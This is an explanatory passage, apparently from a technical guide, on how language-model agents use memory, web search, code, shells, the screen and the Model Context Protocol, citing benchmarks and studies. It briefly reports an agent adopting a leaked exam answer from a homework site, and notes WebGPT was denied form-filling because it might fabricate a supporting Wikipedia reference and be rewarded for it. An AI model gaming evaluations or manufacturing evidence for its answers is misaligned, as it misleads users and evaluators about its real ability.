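The two methods work well together. The harness can save everything, as MemGPT's does, and include a short file of important facts in every request. The model edits that file and searches the full record when it needs more. It can also check its notes against the record, which would not contain details invented in the notes. The drawback is privacy, since anything a user wants forgotten must be deleted from both the file and the record.

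Storing memory inside the network would avoid the calls. While a model reads its context, it keeps a cache of numbers for every token, and researchers have found ways to compress this cache so that it can hold more. Shutova and colleagues note that a large cache still fills the chips' memory and slows the model down. The alternative is to train new facts into the weights, but this made the smaller models in Houliston and colleagues' experiments worse at other tasks. It also suits personal facts badly, because each user would need their own trained version of the model, or at least of some added weights. Outdated facts, such as Anya's old hours, would also be harder to find in the weights than in a text file, which the user can read.

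## How does web search work as a tool?

A web search tool searches pages that strangers wrote, unlike a memory tool, which searches notes that the model or its harness has saved. Developers usually offer web search as a pair of tools. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls them "search" and "visit". The search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of links, each with a short snippet. The visit tool takes a link and returns the page's text or extracts from it.

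Separating search from opening pages saves space in the context, because the model can read the snippets and open only the pages that look useful. If a typical page has 5,000 tokens, ten full pages take up 50,000 tokens, while ten snippets of 50 tokens take up 500.

Suppose a user asks whether the Riverside pool is open on 11 November, a public holiday where they live. A model with two tools named `web_search` and `web_fetch` might proceed like this:

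1. It searches for "Riverside pool opening hours". The first snippet gives the hours as 7:00 to 21:00.
2. It opens that page and finds a note that hours differ on public holidays, but no list of them.
3. It searches again, for "Riverside pool 11 November", and gets a link to a notice from the city council.
4. It opens the notice and reads that the pool is closed that day.
5. It tells the user so, with a link to the notice.

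If the model had stopped after the first step, it would have given the wrong answer with a link to a real page about the right pool. Automatic retrieval, which searches once with the user's own words, could easily have made the same mistake.

### WebGPT

OpenAI built an early version of this cycle before function calling existed. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with ten commands. The model could search with Bing, follow a link, find text on a page, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or stop. Before each command, the harness gave it a fresh summary with the question, the text at the current position on the page, and a few other details. This summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. When the model quoted a passage, the harness stored the text with the page's title and domain. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question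 and these stored references.

GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use the commands, so people first had to demonstrate them. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations, mostly on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. They also had people choose the better of two answers about 21,500 times, and trained a reward model to predict these choices. In the main test, the largest version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and the researchers used the one the reward model scored highest.

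People preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The lead is narrow, but a model that only imitates its demonstrators shouldn't be expected to beat them at all. Much of the improvement came from using a reward model to select the best of 64 answers. People preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the imitating model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

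People also preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put less weight on this result because many questions on the forum get only a few careless replies, and people there want an original explanation rather than a summary of what is already on the web.

People can prefer an answer that is inaccurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

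WebGPT could send queries and follow links but couldn't fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues say they set this limit because a model that could edit Wikipedia might create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and reinforcement learning would then reward it for doing so.

### Training on correct answers

WebGPT's training relied on people to demonstrate searches and judge answers. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) needed only questions with known answers. The model reasons in text and writes a query between two markers. The harness runs the query, inserts the three best passages, and lets the model continue until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise, with no reward for searching or for using the right format. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also used reinforcement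 learning without any examples of good reasoning.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two sets of questions and tested them on seven. The table gives average scores, using the better of two Search-R1 versions for each model size.

| Method | 7 billion parameters (%) | 3 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no extra training | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6 | 22.9 |
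| Search when the model asks, prompting only | 20.6 | 25.5 |
| Fixed retrieval before the answer | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 32.5 |

Without training, the freedom to choose queries was no advantage. Both models did worse when they searched on their own initiative than when the harness searched once for them. Search-R1 then beat fixed retrieval by 12.7 percentage points with the larger model and 5.5 with the smaller. (Masking the retrieved passages mattered too, since the larger model averaged only 34.3% without it.)

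Some of this gain probably doesn't come from search. Reinforcement learning without search raised the larger model's score by 9.5 points, and the main comparison doesn't include a model that combined such training with fixed retrieval. The pattern across the tests is better evidence that the model learned to search. The larger model was tested on five sets it hadn't trained for, and it gained 5 to 7 points over fixed retrieval on the two with mostly single-fact questions. It gained 14 to 22 points on the three that require several facts, where the second query often depends on the first result.

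The experiment used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so the model never had to judge an unreliable website or open a long page. The method also needs short answers that a program can compare, and a report on the causes of a war has no single correct wording. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess receives the same reward as an answer that the passages support.

### When is a search worth making?

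Search-R1's reward also doesn't penalize searches. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when models search too much. It compiles 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. Some of these ask about the future, some contain a false assumption, and others leave out a necessary detail. "What is the capital of Georgia?", for example, could refer to the country or the US state. The right response is to say that the answer is unknown, correct the assumption, or ask what the user means, depending on the question.

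In a test of nine models, search raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% on questions with an answer. On questions without one, search lowered the share of appropriate responses from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that drop, and the other eight lost 2.5 points on average.

To measure cost, Xie and colleagues calculate the number of tokens per correct response:

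TPC = Σ (*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) / (number of correct responses)

For each question, *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads, and *s* the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. On average, TPC doubled from 382 to 765 when the models could search.

That increase doesn't prove that the searches were needless. Suppose a model reads 100 tokens and writes 300, for a weighted total of 325. One search that returns 2,000 tokens raises the total to 1,325, about four times as much. To keep TPC constant, the search would have to quadruple the share of correct responses, which is impossible for a model already right more than a quarter of the time. The metric also ignores the harm of a wrong answer, such as a mistake about a drug dose, which most people would pay for an extra thousand tokens to avoid.

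A test with OpenAI's o4-mini gives clearer evidence of waste. When Xie and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high, TPC rose from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%. In another test, they raised the maximum number of search rounds from 0 to 19. On answerable questions, accuracy improved greatly with the first search and peaked at around seven rounds. On unanswerable questions, the model did steadily worse as it searched more.

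Errors from skipped searches are harder to measure, because researchers have to know which questions a model would have got right if it had searched. Turning search off gives a rough estimate of the effect of skipping every search. In the nine-model test, this lowered scores on answerable questions by 13.3 points. GPT-4o-mini lost 21 points on the answerable questions about events and facts that change, such as where the last World Cup took place.

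These results suggest that a model should search when a fact may have changed or when it is unsure, but should need a stronger reason for each further search. Training on outcomes could teach this if it included questions with no answer and rewarded the model for saying so.

### Scores on browsing benchmarks

BrowseComp, a benchmark from 2025, tests persistence with questions that have short answers but require an agent to piece together evidence that is hard to find. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 83.7% for a single agent and 86.6% for several agents working together. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists 84.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 64.1% for Qwen's own agent. In the August comparison in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Kimi K3 has the highest score, 91.2%.

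A gap of a few points between these scores means little, because developers use different harnesses and search engines. To compare models more fairly, *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a harder test with several languages and images, runs each model both with its provider's built-in search and with a common pair of search and fetch tools. BrowseComp-Plus controls the comparison further by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. Some models still score low on this kind of task. *CAFE* (2026) reports that additional training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to only 7.7%.

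Early in 2026, models were also weak at web searches that involved images. On *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), where the evidence includes images, people solved 68% of the tasks and no model solved more than 40%.

### Answers to test questions found online

An agent with web access may find the test it is being evaluated on. Wang and colleagues studied this problem with medical exam questions, which many websites reproduce. They distinguish three types of leak: a search returns a link to the test's data, a page contains the question or the passage it came from, or a page contains both the question and the answer. In one case, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research found the answer on Chegg, a homework site, and adopted it in place of its own reasoning.

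On MedMCQA, an older medical test, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On MedQA, another medical test, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaked answers inflate scores by up to 4 percentage points. The largest effect was on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions with no suspicious links. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can explain at most two points of the gap. The rest may be because the questions with suspicious links differed in difficulty from those without.

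An agent that finds a leaked answer might have solved the question without it. Anthropic identified 11 answers that relied on leaks in the multi-agent BrowseComp results of Claude Opus 4.6, and when it repeated those questions with the leaks blocked, the agents still got 8 right. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic flagged another 11, of which 5 remained correct. These leaks matter for measurement, but in ordinary use, someone who asks an exam question is usually happy for the model to find a published answer.

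### Do the citations support the claims?

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or is itself wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten systems and found that between 5% and 18% didn't open. Between 3% and 13% of the links also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. Those pages probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real ones.

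A model can invent a link even after a search because it writes the address token by token, like any other text. For some OpenAI models, every dead link appeared to be invented. A program can easily check links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address and looks it up in a web archive. With the tool, GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged.

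A working link says little about whether the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with citations, and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited page. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Support also fell as the researchers allowed more tool calls:

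| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The scoring may exaggerate the problem. If several sentences precede a citation, the method applies the citation to all of them, so a sentence of the model's own analysis can count as an unsupported claim. But the same rule applied to both models, and GPT-5.4 declined much more steeply than the other.

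Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, suggest where such errors arise. They examined three open-source research systems in which some agents read pages, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. For a sample of sentences, they compared what each agent wrote with the text it had received. In MS-Agent, only 0.9% of sentences that summarised a single page had a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 62.0% of sentences that summarised all the pages from a search had one. The two systems use different models, and the mistakes include missing citations as well as invented claims. Still, the contrast fits the decline with more tool calls, since more searches leave more pages to combine.

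The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original source snippets instead of rewritten notes. These changes raised the share of claims with supporting citations by 5%.

A citation can pass all of these checks and still lead to a false claim. Asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought", and it had a source. Popular sites can also crowd out better ones. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for the other models. That may be fine for opinions on a tent, but less so for questions to which experts have published answers. (Web pages can also carry prompt injections, which are a subject for a later section.)

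Nakano and colleagues warn that when people reward convincing references during training, a model learns to pick passages that favour its answer, even if most of the evidence contradicts it. They suggest training models to look for evidence both for and against a claim, so that the person judging the answer sees both.

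## Should a model act through separate functions, code or the screen?

Web search brings information into the context, but to move the meeting with Anya, the model had to change a calendar and send an email. It used typed functions, whose schemas define the arguments they accept. It could also have written a program that called the same functions, or operated the calendar application with mouse and keyboard.

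### The same meeting, moved three ways

Typed functions took four requests to the model. With a program, two are enough. In the first, the model might write this:

```python
events = read_calendar({"from": "2026-10-07", "to": "2026-10-08"})
found = [(e, a) for e in events for a in e["attendees"] if "anya" in a]

if len(found) == 1:
    event, address = found[0]
    start = "2026-10-08" + event["start"][10:]
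    update_event({"event_id": event["event_id"], "start": start})
    send_email({"to": address,
                "body": f"{event['title']} has moved to {start}."})
    print("Moved", event["title"], "to", start)
else:
    print(found)
```

The program changes nothing if it finds two people named Anya, and it updates the calendar before it sends the email. But the model wrote it without seeing the calendar. The program relies on a guess that Anya's address contains "anya", and it doesn't check that three o'clock tomorrow is free. A model that makes separate calls reads tomorrow's events before it picks a time. If `update_event` raises an error, Python stops before sending the email. If the function returns the error as ordinary text, the program continues and emails Anya that the meeting has moved.

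To use the screen, the model gets a screenshot of the calendar and replies with a call such as this:

```json
{"name": "computer",
 "arguments": {"action": "left_click", "x": 812, "y": 430}}
```

The harness clicks at that point and sends back a new screenshot. The model then has to open the event, change the date, save it, switch to the mail program and write the message, which might take a dozen actions.

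All three methods use function calling. The model passes a program as an argument to a tool that runs code, or each click as an argument to a tool that controls the computer. The methods differ in how much one call can do and how much a reader can tell about it from its text.

### CodeAct

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested CodeAct, an early version of the program method. They had 17 models act in Python, in JSON or in a fixed text format. In Python, a model could use loops and conditions and store results in variables. The main test had 82 hand-written tasks, in areas such as finance and travel planning, that usually required several tools. Each model had ten turns per task and saw no worked examples.

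| Model | Python: % solved (average turns) | JSON: % solved (average turns) | Text: % solved (average turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 74.4 (5.5) | 52.4 (7.6) | 53.7 (7.7) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1 (6.6) | 56.1 (7.6) | 45.1 (8.0) |
| Claude 2 | 54.9 (7.2) | 39.0 (8.3) | 29.3 (8.5) |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7 (8.8) | 31.7 (8.6) | 24.4 (8.9) |
| Lemur-70B | 13.4 (9.1) | 15.9 (9.3) | 12.2 (9.4) |

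Python scored best, or tied for best, with 12 of the 17 models. Two of those 12 results were three-way ties, one of them at zero, because most of the open models solved hardly any tasks in any format. The evidence for code comes mainly from the stronger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 61 tasks with Python and 43 with JSON.

A second test suggests that Python's gain came from combining calls. Wang and colleagues also asked for single calls, where loops and variables don't help, and GPT-4 Turbo was right 82.7% of the time with JSON and 76.7% with Python. The limit of ten turns probably widened Python's lead on tasks that needed several calls, since a model that makes one JSON call per turn runs out of turns on a long task. Current models can write several calls in one output, which partly removes that disadvantage.

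### What it costs to pass every result through the model

*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) described a commercial version of the idea at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare turned tools into functions in the programming language TypeScript and had a model write code that called them. Varda and Pai report that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, this way. They suggest this is because models have seen a lot of real TypeScript in training but only a few contrived tool calls. GPT-4 Turbo's results on single calls give reason to doubt that this applies to every model.

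Anthropic released its own version, programmatic tool calling, two months later. Claude writes a Python program, which runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. When the program calls a tool function, it pauses, and the developer's harness receives an ordinary tool call. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the program. Only what the program prints at the end enters Claude's context.

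Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding out which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budget. Each person has 50 to 100 expense items. Suppose these take up 1,500 tokens per person. If the model looks people up one at a time, the harness sends the first person's expenses 20 times, the second person's 19 times, and so on. The model reads

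1,500 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 315,000

tokens of expenses. If it requests all 20 lookups in one output, it reads 30,000. With a program, it reads only the names and totals of the two or three people over budget, perhaps 100 tokens.

Parallel calls can't help when one tool's output is another's input. Anthropic describes an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer record. With separate calls, the model reads the transcript as a result and then writes it out again as an argument. That can add 50,000 tokens, about 25,000 read and 25,000 written. At 50 tokens a second, the writing alone would take more than eight minutes, and the model might make copying mistakes. A program instead passes the transcript from one function to the other in a variable.

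Measured savings are smaller than in these examples because agents also use tokens for reasoning, instructions and the program itself. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports a 38% saving in billed input tokens on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a customer service test in which the model makes only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose 8%. Moving one meeting is more like τ²-bench, since the calendar returns only a few dozen tokens.

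An outside test by AIMultiple, an industry analyst, found that code reduced input tokens by 78.5% but more than doubled output tokens. Tool definitions account for nearly all of the input saving, as they shrank from about 15,400 tokens per call to 3,300. (Large collections of tools are the subject of the next section.)

A model can't detect anything in a result it never reads. Anthropic's example program for the travel question adds up all of a person's expenses for the quarter and compares the total with the travel limit, so it would count a laptop as travel. A model reading the individual items might identify the laptop, but here it receives only a name and a total. Keeping data from the model can also protect privacy, since Anya's email address could go from the calendar to the mail server without reaching the model.

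### Mouse and keyboard

Much software has no interface for programs, or has one that leaves out things people can do by hand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a model can operate such software through the screen without custom integration. But what a click does depends on the window layout, the timing and which window is active. If a notification pushes a row of buttons down just after the model receives a screenshot, a click intended for "Save" may land on "Delete".

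Screen control is also slow. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *cua-speedrun* that standard software takes two to three seconds from an action to the next screenshot, and the model needs time to respond to each one. They timed agents on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of short jobs on a real desktop. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting. At a higher setting it took 127 seconds, or 183 when limited to one action per response.

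When the delay between action and screenshot was cut to 28 milliseconds or less, the average task took longer, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. The usual delay had been giving applications time to respond. After one command to open a "Save As" window, for example, the screenshot arrived before the window did, and the model requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

On short tasks, accuracy is no longer the main problem. In the original OSWorld study, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. The developers of four recent models report scores between 78.7% and 86.1% on a revised version of the benchmark.

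*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while a new email changes what it should claim. The benchmark measures full completion, which is the share of tasks in which everything is right at the end, and also gives a partial score for the checkpoints passed. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average.

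| Agent | Full completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | $25.50 |

An agent can earn a high partial score while finishing very few tasks. If it passed each of 27 checkpoints with an independent probability of 90%, its partial score would be 90%, but it would complete only 6% of tasks. For expense claims, the completion rate is more useful, because a claim with the wrong amount still has to be sent back.

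Results have improved since June, but not all of them are comparable. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a full-completion rate of 21.2% and a partial-credit score of 53.3% for its largest model. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9% on a subset of 52 tasks in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests. That score includes partial credit, so it should be compared with Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8% rather than its full-completion rate of 20.6%. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses a different subset, of 82 tasks.

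Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* forgot stated conditions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Misplaced clicks caused only a minority of failures. The agents also worked outside the screen, with GPT-5.5 devoting 78% of its effort to code, files and program interfaces, compared with 37% for Opus 4.7. The scores therefore reflect the difficulty of long tasks more than the limits of acting through the screen.

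### The same tasks by screen and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents using different interfaces on the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Some agents could use only the screen, while others used the command line, where a user types commands as text, and had a set of prepared "skills" for operating the applications. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. When the researchers filled gaps in the skills, the command-line score rose to 69.3%. They used the test's own checking programs to guide those additions, so a developer shouldn't expect the same gain on new tasks. Still, many of the failures evidently came from missing commands.

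If coverage is the main difference, the gap should nearly disappear when both interfaces offer the same operations. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) tested this by giving the same model the same operations through each interface, on tasks from four competitions. The results were within four percentage points of each other, and the screen did better in two of the four competitions.

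The difference in speed is larger. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task with the command line and 622 with the screen, though it passed more tasks with the screen. The type of task also matters. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) used 45 phone tasks chosen to suit the command line, such as filtering records by several conditions or adding up rows. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, with about half as many steps. But the screen agents listed are fairly small open models, while the command-line agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.7, so the interface alone doesn't explain the gap.

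### The command line as the only tool

If commands are fast but limited by their coverage, a developer might give the model one tool that runs any command. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid describes removing every tool from his own agent except a viewer for media files and Bash, a widely used command-line program, or shell. He reports from experience, without a controlled test, that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) also prefers command-line programs to tools offered through the Model Context Protocol when he works with coding agents.

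The case for a shell is that it needs only one short definition and gives the model access to thousands of existing programs. A model can also send the output of one command straight into another, so intermediate results stay out of the context. With a made-up calendar program named `cal`, finding the meeting takes one line:

```bash
cal list --from 2026-10-07 --to 2026-10-08 | grep -i anya
```

A model that acts through code can write a short script for an operation that nobody foresaw, such as listing every meeting that overlaps another. With typed functions, a developer would have to add a function for this, or the model would have to compare the meetings itself.

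### What a developer can check

A developer can permit, log and check typed functions one at a time. For example, a harness can allow `read_calendar` freely, limit `update_event` to the user's own events, and require approval for `send_email`. With a shell, all three actions go through the same tool and differ only in the command string.

Rules that check a command's text are easy to get wrong. In a tutorial from Vercel, a web-hosting company, the sample code permits any command that begins with an approved word, such as `find`, `cat` or `echo`. It would therefore permit `find . -delete`, which deletes every file in the current folder. Logs can also miss what a command does. Anthropic's sample code for its Bash tool records each command with the first 200 characters of its output. The entry for `python move.py` would show little about what happened unless someone kept a copy of the script.

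| How the model sends the email to Anya | What the harness receives | What a simple rule can check |
|---|---|---|
| Typed function | `send_email` with an address and a body | The action, the recipient and the text |
| Program that calls typed functions | The same call, marked as coming from a program | The same |
| Shell | A command, perhaps with the text in a separate file | The wording of the command |
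| Screen | A click at two coordinates | Almost nothing without interpreting the screenshot |

In Anthropic's version of programmatic calling, each call inside the program still reaches the harness separately, with a `caller` field that identifies the program, so a developer can apply the same rules as to direct calls. Getting a person's approval is harder, because the program waits only about four minutes for a result. If the user doesn't approve a `send_email` call in that time, the call times out and Claude typically tries again. A retry that runs the whole program also repeats the steps before the email. Setting a meeting to the same time twice is harmless, but the retry could also pay a bill twice. Anthropic also doesn't support strict schema enforcement for these calls.

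Checking calls one at a time can also miss mistakes. If a program reads a customer list and then emails each customer, every call may be acceptable by itself even though the user wanted only one email. Carey's *Code Mode*, a follow-up to Varda and Pai's post, describes code as "a compact plan", and someone who reads this plan before it runs can see the loop but not the values. In the program that moves Anya's meeting, for example, the recipient is just `address` until the calendar replies. To check both the plan and the recipient, a developer has to review the program before it runs and the calls as they arrive.

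Developers can also restrict the shell itself with Docker's *Script Tool*, which lets them turn a shell command into a named tool with typed arguments. In Docker's example, the model can deploy software only to "staging" or "production". ZenML, which makes software for building agents, considers raw commands suitable for exploring a service and typed actions better once the agent has selected a specific step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* and *ClawGUI* (2026) both recommend structured commands where they exist and the screen for everything else.

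For the meeting, a developer might let the model search the calendar through a shell but send email only through `send_email`, with the user's approval. This works only if the shell can't send email too. If the shell has internet access and the user's mail password, the model can send the message from there without the harness showing the user a draft.

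## How are many tools connected to many models?

To offer `send_email` to a model, someone has to write code that connects the harness to a mail service. If each connector works in only one application, ten applications that use the same 50 services need 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs one adapter, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60. An eleventh application then adds one adapter instead of 50 connectors. The standard saves work only when applications share services, since a single application with 50 services would need 50 connectors without it and 51 adapters with it.

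Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. It specifies how an application finds out which tools a service offers and how it asks the service to run them. The model still chooses tools by function calling, as it would with functions from the application's developer.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and it contains the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's own computer or over the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that handles the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* lists three kinds of thing that a server can offer:

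- Tools are functions such as `update_event`.
- Resources are data, such as a file or the week's calendar, that the host can add to the context.
- Prompts are reusable templates, such as a standard request for a summary of the week's meetings.

Suppose the calendar and the mail service in the meeting example each have an MCP server. The host's clients begin by asking both servers for their tools:

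```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

The calendar server replies with a list, shortened here to one tool:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [
    {"name": "update_event",
     "description": "Changes the start time of an existing calendar event.",
     "inputSchema": {"type": "object", "properties": { ... }}}],
  "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "private"}}
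```

The last line lets the client reuse the list for five minutes. The host combines the lists from both servers and converts them to the format of the model provider's interface. When the model writes a call to `update_event`, the host works out which server offers that tool, and the client sends this message:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_event",
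  "arguments": {"event_id": "ev_318", "start": "2026-10-08T15:00"}}}
```

(Real requests also include the protocol version and the client's capabilities.) The server moves the meeting and returns a result, which the host adds to the context. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that the model exchanges messages only with the host.

Two servers may both offer a tool named `search`. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), asks for unique names only within one server and recommends that hosts add a prefix to tell such tools apart. It also allows servers to annotate a tool's behaviour, for example to mark it as read-only, which the basic function-calling format can't do. Hosts must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. (Malicious servers are a subject for a later section.)

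Services that share a protocol can still work differently. One calendar might take a start and an end time, and another a start time and a length in minutes. The author of a custom connector can hide that difference in code. With MCP, a model connected to both calendars receives two definitions and has to follow each correctly.

### Adoption by Anthropic's rivals

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced in April that it would do the same. In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), written by an MCP core maintainer who works at Microsoft, describes the aim as standards that don't favour any vendor. Because Anthropic can't change the protocol alone, its competitors take less risk by relying on it.

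Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) were being downloaded more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, four times as often as at the start of the year. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, provides better evidence of use. It reports in the MCP maintainers' July 2026 release post that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

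### The revision of July 2026

Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that MCP's designers built it for one application talking to a program on the same computer, where a lasting connection made sense. Each connection began with a handshake, in which the client and server exchanged versions and capabilities. The server could then assign a session ID for the client to include in every later request. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that the handshake was mandatory but the session ID was optional.

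Sessions cause trouble when a service runs on many machines. If one of 20 machines opens a session with a client, either all of that client's requests have to go to the same machine, or all 20 have to share a record of open sessions. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Every request now contains what the server needs to process it, so any machine can answer.

A server may still need to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. In the specification's example, the tool `create_basket` returns the ID `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes that ID to `add_item`. The Model Context Protocol maintainers prefer this to hidden session data because the model can see the ID and use it with several tools. The calendar's `ev_318` works the same way. However, if the harness summarises a long conversation and omits the ID, the basket still exists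 but the model can't reach it.

Sessions had also let servers vary their tools from one connection to another. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a system at Prime Video that revealed tools to agents as they needed them and relied on the session ID. *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes, says that tool lists no longer vary by connection but may still depend on the user's permissions. A system like Prime Video's therefore has to track which tools it has revealed some other way, for instance in the host.

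Servers can still ask the user questions, but only while handling a call. Suppose the calendar server finds that Anya already has an appointment at three tomorrow. It can return a result marked `input_required` that asks whether to move the meeting anyway. The client asks the user, then resends the original call with the answer. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to have users confirm queries that would delete data.

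The maintainers also deprecated three features, which will keep working for at least twelve months:

| Feature | What it does | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which folders the client is working with | Tool arguments, resource addresses or server settings |
| Sampling | Lets a server request text from the host's model | The server's own access to a model provider |
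| Logging | Sends log messages from server to client | Standard error output or OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard |

Jaiswal says sampling made it less clear what the host and the server should each trust, because servers could call back into the client's model to generate text. With sampling's replacement, whoever runs the server also pays for that text, instead of the host.

Two other features are now official extensions, which can change separately from the core protocol. With Tasks, a server that starts a long job immediately returns an ID that the client can use to check on progress, even after a crash. MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or a chart, which the host displays in an isolated frame. The revision isn't fully compatible with older software, but the maintainers say they don't intend breaking changes to become the norm.

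### What a large catalogue costs

MCP makes it easy to add tools, but in the simplest arrangement the model has to read every tool's definition. In Anthropic's example, five servers with 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. The number of tools is only a rough guide to how many tokens they use. Slack's 11 tools use about 21,000 tokens, or 1,900 each, while GitHub's 35 use about 26,000, or 740 each.

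If the harness offered all 58 tools in the meeting example, the four requests would include 220,000 tokens of definitions, most of them about unrelated services. Most providers cache the start of the context to avoid processing it again for each request, but a change to the tool list invalidates that cache. Under the July revision, servers should therefore list their tools in the same order every time.

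Long tool lists also lead to wrong choices. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing incorrect arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude chooses less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 tools.

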